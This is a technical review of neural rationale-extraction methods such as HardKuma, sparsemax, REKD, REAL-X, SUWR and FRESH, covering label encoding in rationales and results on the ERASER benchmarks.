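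Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, repeated the comparison with five random starting points per method and found that HardKuma varied least among the methods that sample their masks. Its average F1 score (which combines precision with the share of correct items found, and is 1 at best) on SST was 0.80, against 0.76 for REINFORCE. But HardKuma needed careful tuning for each dataset, and some runs ended with empty rationales. On the beer reviews, the match with human annotations ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 between runs, and the share of selected text from 0 to 17 per cent, while the squared error of the predicted ratings ranged only from 0.016 to 0.020. A run that selected nothing predicted ratings almost as well as the best run, so someone who checked only the prediction error could easily have missed the failure.

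### Sparse attention

The SNLI experiment instead put the mask on attention weights, in a network that compares every word of the first sentence with every word of the second and gives each pair a weight. A 14-word sentence and an 8-word sentence make 112 pairs. Bastings and colleagues drew each weight from a HardKuma distribution and aimed for 10 per cent non-zero weights. The trained network kept 8.5 per cent, or about ten of the 112 pairs, and lost one point of accuracy.

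Attention weights normally come from the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so no weight is exactly zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced an alternative, sparsemax, that can assign exact zeros without random sampling. Sparsemax returns the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every score and setting negative results to zero. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, softmax gives 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, while sparsemax subtracts 0.4 and gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

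Sparsemax has exact gradients and is easy to train, but it gives no control over how many weights stay nonzero. A variant called fusedmax, which favours equal weights for neighbouring words, is even less predictable. When Guerreiro and Martins used it to select rationales from SST, the average share of the text it kept ranged from 14 to 100 per cent between runs. Their own method, SPECTRA, uses a similar deterministic selector but limits how many words it can keep. On the beer reviews, it matched the human annotations with an average F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for HardKuma, and SPECTRA's worst run scored 0.56.

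In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether a few non-zero attention weights identify the words that mattered. They used two sentiment tasks and one topic task, with recurrent networks and transformers. In most such networks, attention acts on internal vectors, one per word position. Each vector already contains information from many other words, so giving zero weight to the vector at "superb" does not remove "superb" from the computation.

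To measure this mixing, Meister and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly each input word influenced each internal vector. They summarised the spread of influence by its entropy, scaled from 0 when one word has all the influence to 1 when all words have the same influence. For recurrent networks on the IMDb film reviews, the entropy was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. For transformers on SST, it fell from 0.73 to 0.63, which is still far from one word per vector. The attention weights agreed much better with the importance of the internal vectors than with the importance of the words, and their agreement with the importance of the words got worse as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues suggest that a network with sparse attention may move information into the few vectors it still uses.

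One of their supporting results is hard to interpret. They state that influence on the prediction spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser, and cite correlations between −0.41 and −0.94 with a parameter that controls sparsity. But they define that parameter so that larger values mean sparser attention, and a negative correlation would mean that influence becomes more concentrated. The argument about mixed vectors doesn't depend on this result, and it also explains why the SNLI experiment is a better case for sparse attention. The SNLI network has no recurrent layers, so each vector it compares represents a single word, and an attention weight of zero removes the link between two words.

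Later work has used sparse attention to simplify the network's internal computation rather than to find important words. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained two finished language models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, with a random gate on every attention link between two positions in the text. They reversed the objective of Bastings and colleagues, minimising the expected number of open gates subject to a limit on the prediction loss, enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. The share of active links fell to 0.22 per cent for GPT-2, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and to 0.44 per cent for OLMo, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

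Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that accounted for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads (the separate attention units within each layer), compared with 61 in the original. Across all the tasks, circuits in the original models had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many links as those in the sparse models. For each model, they tried replacing the removed parts with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

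These findings are compatible with those of Meister and colleagues, because a small circuit can still carry information from many words. The circuits also belong to the retrained model, and the original may have computed its predictions differently, even though the nearly equal loss shows that the two models predict text about equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of this approach. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour.

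### Hard masks with approximate gradients

Many later rationale models train their selectors with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a way of drawing random choices: add noise from the Gumbel distribution to the score of each option and take the option with the highest total. Taking the highest has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a softmax at temperature $\tau$. For a word with a score $Z_1$ for keeping and $Z_0$ for dropping, the soft sample is

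$$S = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{Z_1 - Z_0 + G_1 - G_0}{\tau}\right)$$

where $G_1$ and $G_0$ are the noise. The difference between two Gumbel variables has the same distribution as $\log u - \log(1-u)$, so $S$ is the binary concrete variable from which the hard concrete is made.

The straight-through version rounds $S$ to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor, but computes the gradient as if it had not been rounded. If $S$ is 0.3, it is rounded to 0 and the predictor receives nothing from the word, but training still adjusts the selector as though the mask entry varied continuously. Unlike HardKuma, this method never gives the predictor a partly masked word, even during training.

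The straight-through gradient is biased, so it can be wrong even on average. Suppose that a word with weight $m$ gives a loss of $0.020 + 0.010m - 0.020m^2$. Dropping the word gives a loss of 0.020 and keeping it gives 0.010, so training should make keeping it more likely. But the slope of the loss is +0.010 at $m = 0$ and −0.030 at $m = 1$. The simplest straight-through estimator uses the slope at whichever value was drawn. If the word is kept with probability 0.2, the average gradient is $0.8 \times 0.010 + 0.2 \times (-0.030) = +0.002$, which makes the word less likely to be kept. More samples would not correct this, though they would help REINFORCE, which is noisier here but correct on average.

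Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, describe the same trade-off throughout this family of methods. Lowering the temperature of the Gumbel-softmax version reduces the bias but makes the gradients noisier. A newer estimator, ReinMax, in effect averages the slopes at both ends, which gives exactly the right answer in the example, −0.010. Its gradients are also noisier, with a standard deviation of 7.4 in a test on an image model, against 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. Wang and Bui propose two variants to reduce this noise.

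Neither REINFORCE nor the Gumbel-softmax did better in every experiment. When Jang and colleagues trained a network with binary units to complete images of handwritten digits, REINFORCE reached a loss of 72.0 and the straight-through Gumbel-softmax 59.3. For generating such images, the losses were 112.2 and 111.5, while samples without rounding reached 105.0. For rationales, Guerreiro and Martins found that a Gumbel-softmax selector did worse than REINFORCE on SST (an F1 of 0.70 against 0.76) but better on hotel reviews (0.83 against 0.66). HardKuma beat both methods on both datasets.

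### Learning rationales from a larger model

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, use the straight-through estimator in a method called REKD. They find that the mutual dependence of selector and predictor in joint training hurts small networks more than large ones. REKD addresses this with knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" rationale model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher".

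In REKD, the teacher also consists of a selector and a predictor. The student's loss has four parts. Two come from the student's own task and measure its prediction error and the squared difference between the number of words it selects and a target number. The other two measure how far its soft selection of each word and its predicted class probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the student first imitates weak preferences between words and later nearly definite choices.

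The squared length penalty applies to each text separately and penalises rationales that are shorter than the target as well as those that are longer. With a target of 10 per cent and a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), it pushes the selector towards about 26 tokens in a full-length review, even if three would be enough. The length of such a rationale is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the model needed.

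Dai and Goebel tested the method on IMDb film reviews with three sizes of BERT, a transformer for analysing text. These are the average accuracies over ten runs, with rationales of about 10 per cent of the text:

| Model | Full text | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale with REKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

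REKD raised the two students' accuracy by 2.5 and 2.9 points. Both students also did better with a tenth of the text than the same networks did with all of it, but the full-text networks had no teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that reading less helps. On images, where the rationale is a set of small patches, the gains were larger. With about 15 per cent of the patches, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 dataset rose from 88.9 to 96.8 per cent for the larger student and from 79.7 to 93.6 per cent for the smaller.

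Further tests on CIFAR-10 showed that nearly all of the gain came from imitating the teacher's selections, so making those selections was evidently the hard part of the task. The larger student reached 96.7 per cent accuracy when it imitated only the selections. When it imitated only the predictions, it reached 70.2 per cent, well below its accuracy with no teacher.

Dai and Goebel judge rationales only by the accuracy achieved at a given length. They don't consider agreement with human annotations an objective measure, because it would penalize a faithful rationale from a model that had learned, for example, to predict cancer from the name of a hospital. But accuracy can fail to detect encoding, where the pattern of selection reveals the label. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that joint training can still lead to encoding, though they expect imitation of a teacher to restrict it. However, the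 teacher learned by the same joint training, so a student could copy the teacher's encoding along with its selections without losing accuracy.

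## Rationales that signal the label instead of explaining it

Suppose a selector keeps only the first word of a favourable review and only the second word of an unfavourable one. From the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and the ending wonderful", it keeps "The". If the reviewer had hated the film, it would have kept "plot". Neither word expresses an opinion, but a predictor trained with this selector soon learns what each position means. Together, the two networks classify reviews as accurately as the selector could on its own. The predictor uses only the one-word rationale, so the usual argument that such systems are faithful by construction still applies.

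This code works only if the predictor can tell where the kept word stood in the review, for instance because mask tokens replace the removed words. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a version that doesn't need positions. The rationale has one word for a positive review and two for a negative one, so the predictor can get the label by counting the words.

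This is encoding, which *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls degeneration. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an exact definition. Let $v$ be a set of positions in the text, $x_v$ the words at those positions, and $E_v = 1$ if the selector keeps exactly those positions. A selector encodes if, for some rationales $w$ that it produces,

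$$q(y \mid x_v = w, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = w)$$

Perhaps half of all reviews that begin with "The" are positive, but when this selector keeps "The", the review is nearly always positive. The selector's choice of word therefore gives information about the label that someone who reads only the word cannot recover.

An encoded rationale can also look sensible. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a reviewer had a terrible day and found the film not great. A selector can detect the negative verdict from "not great" but keep "terrible" as the rationale, because "terrible" is the stronger sign of a bad review, even though here it describes the day.

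### One pixel per digit

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found encoding in L2X, a 2018 method that trains a selector and a predictor together and keeps a fixed number of input features, such as words or pixels. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, keeping only one of the 784 pixels in each. L2X still classified 96.0 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network that used every pixel. The selector had evidently recognised the digit and used the pixel's position to signal it to the predictor. When they gave the same pixels to a network that had not been trained with the selector, its accuracy was 11.4 per cent, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

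They also proved that joint training favours this outcome. Their first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that each additional feature raises the penalty. The best solution then keeps at most one feature. The proof counts masks. With $D$ features, the number of masks that keep at most $j$ of them is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{D}{i}$$

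For $j = 1$ there are $D + 1$ possible masks, so every class can have its own. The selector classifies the full input and outputs the mask for that class, and the predictor maps the mask back to the class. The prediction is perfect, and a mask with two features would only increase the penalty. If there are only two classes, one of the masks can be empty.

A related lemma covers uncertain labels, where each mask stands for a set of class probabilities. A 145-word review has 10,586 masks that select at most two words, enough to encode the probability of a positive label to four decimal places.

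These lemmas describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that numerical ratings, which Lei and colleagues used with a squared-error objective, give the selector finer feedback and make codes less likely. In the paper's reimplementation of that method, precision on beer appearance was 90.1 per cent with ratings and 86.1 per cent with positive and negative labels.

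A rationale can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each showing 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ in 90 per cent of cases, and if $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ in 90 per cent of cases. A selector can look at $c$ and then keep only $a$ or only $b$. A predictor that copies whichever coin it receives is right 90 per cent of the time, as often as if it had all three. Jethani and colleagues prove in another lemma that in branching processes like this one, the best jointly trained solution leaves out every feature that only decides the branch, because the choice of the other features already reveals the branch. The explanations therefore never include $c$, even though it affects every prediction.

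Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value means a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation could show the scan but omit the blood test that made it relevant. On three artificial datasets with one feature that determines which others matter, L2X kept that feature in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. They attribute those cases to limits that let L2X keep more features than it needed.

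### Random fragments of beer reviews

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports an experiment on 30,338 beer reviews labelled positive or negative for aroma. The researchers trained a selector to keep about 10 per cent of each review, in few separate pieces. They did not train it to help with prediction, so its choices were random with respect to the label. They then trained a predictor on the resulting fragments of about 14 words. Its accuracy on the training reviews reached about 95 per cent, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. But when they gave the same fragments to the full-text predictor, it was right only about 58 per cent of the time. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned to treat irrelevant patterns as signs of the label.

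The figure of 58 per cent probably understates how much information about the label the fragments contain, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a predictor trained on a random tenth of the words reached 65.7 per cent on beer appearance, compared with 87.6 per cent for the full text. Much of the 95 per cent training accuracy is likely to be memorisation, because the fragment predictor did poorly on new reviews. A working code would carry over to new reviews, as it did for L2X, because the selector applies the same rule to every input. The experiment is good evidence that a predictor can fit meaningless fragments, but weaker evidence that the selector and predictor had developed a code.

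The paper's explanation of how a code can start is more convincing. Take 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that all contain full stops and commas, so that neither mark is related to the label. A selector with random starting weights might keep a full stop in 550 of the positive reviews and 450 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest. Now 55 per cent of the rationales with a full stop are positive. In symbols, with $T$ for the full stop and $g$ for the selector,

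$$P(Y{=}1 \mid T) = 0.50, \qquad P(Y{=}1 \mid T, g) = 0.55$$

The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a slightly positive sign. Keeping a full stop in a positive review then lowers the loss, so the selector learns to do it more often, which strengthens the correlation between full stops and positive reviews. In a hand-picked example from the paper, the entire rationale for a positive rating of a beer's appearance is one full stop. Cleaning the data beforehand cannot prevent this, because the selector creates the correlation during training.

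### An adversary for the unselected words

Under a code like this, the words that express the opinion stay outside the rationale. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector pays a penalty of

$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\; 0)$$

where $L_p$ is the error of the main predictor, $L_c$ that of the complement predictor, and $h$ a margin. If the selector keeps only "The", the complement predictor still has "superb" and "wonderful", so $L_c$ is low and the selector pays. To avoid the penalty, it has to move informative words into the rationale.

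The paper combines this adversary with an informed selector, which first classifies the full text and then uses the predicted class to choose the words. These are the results for positive and negative ratings of beer appearance, with 10 per cent of the text selected:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision against annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training (Lei and colleagues) | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Joint training with adversary | 83.5% | 86.5% |
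| Informed selector | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Informed selector with adversary | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Without the adversary, the informed selector almost matched the full text's accuracy of 87.6 per cent, but its precision fell by 18 points, as one would expect if it was passing on the class it had been given. Adding the adversary restored the precision and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a harder test, the reviews contained only sentences about appearance. A separate predictor trained on the words that the informed selector had left out reached 85.8 per cent accuracy, against 87.1 for the full text, so taking out the selected words had removed almost nothing of value. With the adversary, the accuracy from the left-out words fell to 73.6 per cent.

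Zheng and colleagues object that a selector can satisfy the complement predictor and still use a code. It can keep all the words that express an opinion and add one or two opening words as a signal, while the predictor uses only the signal. The complement predictor then cannot predict the label from the remaining words, and the rationale looks better than before. The selector can also hide the code by deciding on the label first and then keeping the three most positive or most negative words to match.

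In the three-coin example, the selector defeats the adversary without any such disguise. When $c$ is 1 and the selector keeps $a$, the remaining coins predict the label no better than chance. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, a test that retrains a model on the unselected features, gives this selector the best possible score even though the selector hides $c$.

Zheng and colleagues think the underlying problem is that nobody understands how the selector chooses. They tested this on sentences from film reviews by replacing single words with synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice". Among replacements that left the prediction unchanged, the rationale changed in 33.5 per cent of cases for a HardKuma model and 22.6 per cent for a REINFORCE model. In over 70 per cent of HardKuma's changes, the word that entered or left the rationale was not the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine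 learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would produce. If experts cannot anticipate what a selector will keep, they are unlikely to notice when its choices signal the label. Unstable rationales do not prove encoding, though, since several sets of words can support the same prediction.

### Predictors that never see the selector's choices

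Another remedy is to stop the predictor from learning the selector's code for the label. Training the predictor separately is not enough if, as in FRESH, it still learns from the selector's rationales. *Don't be fooled* (2023) similarly argues that tests that retrain a model on the altered inputs can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the positions of the removed features.

Jethani and colleagues instead train the predictor on random subsets. For each input, a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, and the predictor's weights $\theta$ maximise

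$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\; \mathbb{E}_{r_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)} \big[\log q_\theta(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

where $m(x,r)$ is the input with a mask token in place of each dropped feature. These masks have no connection to the label, so the predictor can learn only from the values of the kept features. In REAL-X, a selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor, with an L0 penalty on their number. EVAL-X is a predictor of the same kind that serves as an independent test of any selector. The 11.4 per cent for L2X came from EVAL-X. The other results on the digits were as follows, where INVASE is another joint method and BASE-X is a joint version of REAL-X:

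| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X kept most of its accuracy when the predictor changed. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, though they were judging plausibility.

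A code can still pass this test if it uses words that EVAL-X already associates with the label. For example, EVAL-X would predict a bad review from the word "terrible" in the reviewer's description of their day, even without being trained with the selector. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) presents two simple encoding schemes for text that achieved optimal EVAL-X scores.

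REAL-X can also leave out features that determine the label, because its selector still has access to the whole input. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) demonstrated this in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, using ten binary features and a label computed from products of pairs of them. They calculated the lowest error achievable with a given number of features if the choice of features conveys nothing beyond their values. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all had errors below this limit, so their selections must have carried extra information. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten.

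### Selecting without looking ahead

Oosterhuis and colleagues also derive a condition that rules out such leaks. The probability of selecting a set of features may depend only on the values of those features, so if two reviews have the same words at the kept positions, the selector must be equally likely to make that selection in both. The first-word code violates this condition because it keeps "The" in a good review and drops it in a bad review that also begins with "The".

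Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets the condition by revealing the input step by step:

1. The selector starts with nothing and chooses its first feature without having seen the input.
2. It sees the value of that feature, and then either stops or chooses another.
3. It repeats this step until it stops or reaches a limit, and it can never remove a feature that it has seen.

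With the three coins, SUWR can look at $c$ and then at the coin it points to, so the explanation contains both coins, including $c$, which decided the branch. If the limit is one coin, the choice made by a selector that does not signal the label cannot depend on the coins' values. Always showing $a$, for example, is then the best it can do, and gives the right label in 70 per cent of cases instead of 90.

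On images of digits and clothing, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X at the same number of selected pixels or patches. It recognised one pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each. Oosterhuis and colleagues did not test it on text, which would be harder. The centre of a clothing image is a good place to start for any item, but the opinion in a review can be anywhere. The selector would have to choose its first position without seeing any of the text and keep every uninformative word it selected before finding the opinion, so the guarantee would probably make rationales much longer.

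### Training against an attacker

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* keeps joint training and adds a third network, an attacker, which selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can fool it by selecting a full stop from a negative one. The predictor learns to predict the true label from the selector's words and to give both classes equal probability when it receives the attacker's words.

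A negative review may also contain genuine praise, and the attacker will select that too. The paper calculates what this does to the predictor. If the selector presents a positive phrase from a share $P_1$ of positive reviews, and the attacker presents it from a share $P_2$ of negative ones, the predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}$$

For praise that occurs in 80 per cent of positive reviews and 20 per cent of negative ones, this is 0.90. For a full stop, which occurs in every review, it is 0.75. The extra training therefore does not by itself make the predictor ignore full stops, but it makes them a worse choice than real praise, so the selector can reduce its loss by abandoning the code.

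In the experiments, the attacker usually succeeded against ordinary joint training. Against a predictor with the extra training, it succeeded about half the time, which is chance level. The match with human annotations (F1) improved in all nine comparisons on the beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. However, all the text results came from a single random starting point. F1 also measures only plausibility, and a disguised code can look plausible too.

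### Replacing the objective

All the joint methods so far train the selector to maximise the mutual information between the rationale and the label, which is how much the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label. In practice, they minimise prediction error. A selector can do this very well by encoding the label in its choice of which words to keep, because the objective rewards information in the mask as much as information in the words.

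Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, criticise this objective for a different reason. They took the annotated sentences of beer reviews, replaced some of the words with random words from the rest of the review, and measured how well a trained predictor did. Once about 60 per cent of the words were from the annotated sentences, adding more of them improved the prediction much less. As with "superb" and "wonderful" in the film review, one clear opinion is almost enough to predict the label, so the last part of a rationale can be noise instead of a second opinion with little effect on the prediction.

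Their alternative trains the selector to maximise the norm (the length) of the vector that the predictor computes from the rationale. Inputs that resemble what a network has learned tend to produce long vectors, and unfamiliar inputs short ones. The predictor still trains on the labels. Liu and colleagues compared F1 scores over five random starting points, with about 15 per cent of the text selected:

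| Dataset | Joint training | With attacker | Norm objective | Norm and prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

In this comparison, the attacker's gains are between 0.3 and 1.8 points. The paper that introduced it reported a larger gain on hotel service, from 33.5 to 47.1, but used shorter rationales and took its baseline figure from earlier work. On beer aroma, scores from ordinary joint training had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across starting points, which is larger than any gain in the table, so comparisons based on one starting point are unreliable.

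The norm objective gives better results, but it has no specific protection against encoding. Although it does not directly reward the selector for signalling the label, a predictor that has learned to rely on full stops may well produce long vectors for them, and the selector would then keep choosing full stops.

### Why short rationales hide a code

Explaining the three coins without encoding takes two of them, while the code takes one and predicts just as accurately. A researcher looking for the shortest rationale at a given accuracy will therefore prefer the code. EVAL-X also ranks the code higher if the limit is one coin. Puli and colleagues prove that only explanations without encoding can reach its highest possible score, but no explanation can reach that score with a one-coin limit. A selector that uses $c$ to choose which coin to show, without showing $c$ itself, then scores better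 than one that always shows $a$. With a limit of two coins, the explanation without encoding scores higher. Puli and colleagues propose another test, STRIPE-X, which builds on a direct measure of how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond their values. They used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models had produced for the sentiment of film reviews.

EVAL-X is also almost never trained on short rationales. Its training inputs keep each word with probability one half, so a 145-word review is cut to 15 words or fewer less than once in $10^{23}$ draws. Its evaluation of a rationale containing 10 per cent of the words is therefore an extrapolation. On data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of features, and its scores (areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect) were at most 0.027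 too low. Repeating that check for every subset of the words in a full review would be infeasible.

When the rationale is short, it is also harder to interpret how well the remaining words predict the label. In the reviews that contained only sentences about appearance, the selectors kept about eight words. Even with the adversary, the remaining words predicted the label with 73.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 51 per cent for guessing. A selector that does not encode the label must still leave out some opinions if it can keep only eight words, so high accuracy could result from either encoding or the strict length limit.

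Short rationales also remove context that a human reader needs. The clause "My day was terrible" is clearly not about the film, but a rationale containing only "terrible" looks like a good reason to label the review negative.

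## Training the selector and the predictor separately: FRESH and the ERASER benchmark

In joint training, the selector learns from the predictor's errors, so a code can develop between them. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, removed this feedback by training the two parts one after the other. They did this mainly because joint training needed a lot of tuning and still gave very different results between runs.

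### Three steps

Their method, FRESH, works as follows:

1. An ordinary classifier learns to predict labels from full texts. FRESH uses it only to score how important each word is.
2. A simple rule keeps a fixed share of each text, either the words with the highest scores or the unbroken span with the highest total.
3. A new classifier, the predictor, learns to predict the labels from the kept words alone.

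For the thirteen-word film review, 20 per cent is about three words. The three highest-scoring words might be "superb", "wonderful" and "thin", while the best three-word span might be "acting is superb".

Jain and colleagues used BERT or a close relative for both classifiers and tried two kinds of score. BERT adds a marker to the start of each text and classifies the text from the marker's vector, so one score is the attention weight that links the marker to each word. The other is the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in a word's vector would change the output. Meister and colleagues found that attention weights are a poor guide to which words mattered, but FRESH doesn't need a good guide, because the predictor never receives the discarded words, however poor the selection in step 2.

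Jain and colleagues also trained a selector network to imitate the rule in step 2. This did not raise accuracy, but training the network on human annotations as well helped slightly on one of two datasets.

### Accuracy, variance and human readers

The table gives average F1 scores over five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The task in SST and the film reviews is to classify sentiment. In AG News it is to identify the topic of a news story, in Evidence Inference the effect of a treatment in a medical trial, and in MultiRC whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. FRESH uses attention scores here, and all three rationale methods select separate words.

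| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | – | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
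| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

FRESH's score varied by at most 0.06 between runs, while the method of Lei and colleagues varied by 0.37 on SST and HardKuma by 0.61 on AG News. FRESH came close to the full-text score on long reviews but not on short sentences. On SST, where a fifth of the text is three or four words, the score fell from 0.90 with the full text to 0.81 with FRESH. Using gradients to score the words raised FRESH's result to 0.66 on MultiRC but lowered it to 0.68 on SST.

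The comparison is somewhat unfair to joint training. The joint models often selected the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the models' selections to the target length at test time. A predictor trained on long selections then received short ones. Jain and colleagues also did not tune HardKuma, which Guerreiro and Martins later found needs tuning.

In a user study, crowd workers tried to guess the labels of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC items from the rationales, with three workers for each item. From FRESH's spans, they got 92 per cent of the film reviews right, compared with 99 per cent from human rationales and 88 per cent from the spans of Lei and colleagues. But they got 84 per cent right from random spans, because a span covering 30 per cent of a film review contains more than 200 words. On MultiRC, they got 69 per cent right from FRESH's spans and 65 per cent from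 random ones. They rated spans easier to read than scattered words (3.7 against 2.5 out of 5 on MultiRC). The study is therefore stronger evidence for using spans than for the particular spans FRESH selects.

### What the guarantee covers

Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction, but as with joint training, this faithfulness covers only the predictor. FRESH does not explain why the original full-text classifier gave a certain score. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot explain why it selected a given rationale, or how the predictor uses it.

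In FRESH, a model that has processed the whole text selects the rationale. The word-counting code that Zheng and colleagues described has the same three stages. FRESH rules out that code by keeping a fixed share of the words, so the number kept no longer depends on the label. Separate training also means that the first classifier isn't rewarded for helping the second, but information can still leak. If the first classifier predicts "negative" and gives its highest scores to negative words, the rationale reveals that prediction to the second.

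Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a dominant selector. In one of their invented examples, a reviewer lists the good and bad points of a book holder, and the selector keeps only "nice", which leaves the predictor little basis for a negative label. In another, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector chooses a negative label because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews. It then keeps "disappointed" instead of "Iran" because it was trained on the choices of human annotators, who would not mark "Iran". FRESH could have this second problem if its selector were trained on human annotations.

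Jacovi and Goldberg also tested how much the masks reveal without any words. They gave a separate network only the zeros and ones and had it guess each model's prediction:

| Dataset | Chance | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.0 | 52.2 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| IMDb | 50.0 | 54.2 | 69.1 | – |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 38.9 | 33.5 | – |

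FRESH's masks revealed less than those of the joint methods on four of six datasets, as one would expect without the feedback, but more than chance on all six. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that this doesn't prove that the predictors use the signal. The signal may also reflect text length rather than a code, because a mask is as long as its text and news stories on different topics may differ in length. In a second test, they predicted the models' decisions from counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words. On AG News, these predictions were 41.4 per cent accurate with counts from the full text and 43.3 per cent accurate with counts from FRESH's rationales, so selection added only about two points to what the full text revealed.

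They propose reversing the order, so that the classifier first makes its prediction from the full text and the selector then looks for words that lead the same classifier to the same prediction. The selection cannot influence the decision, and accuracy does not fall. But this guarantees only that the selected words are sufficient for the prediction. In the film review, "superb" alone would be sufficient even though the classifier also relied on "wonderful".

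### Seven datasets with human rationales

Researchers had been testing rationale methods on different data with different measures. To make results comparable, DeYoung and colleagues collected seven datasets in ERASER. Annotators agreed fairly well about what to mark, with average kappa ranging from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.85 on FEVER. ERASER measures agreement between a model and the annotators mainly with an F1 score over words. For methods that rank words instead of selecting them, it uses the area under the precision-recall curve.

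These results are for Lei and colleagues' method, trained only on the labels. The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Task score | Match with human rationales (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a medical treatment | 4,761 | 0.461 | 0.000 |
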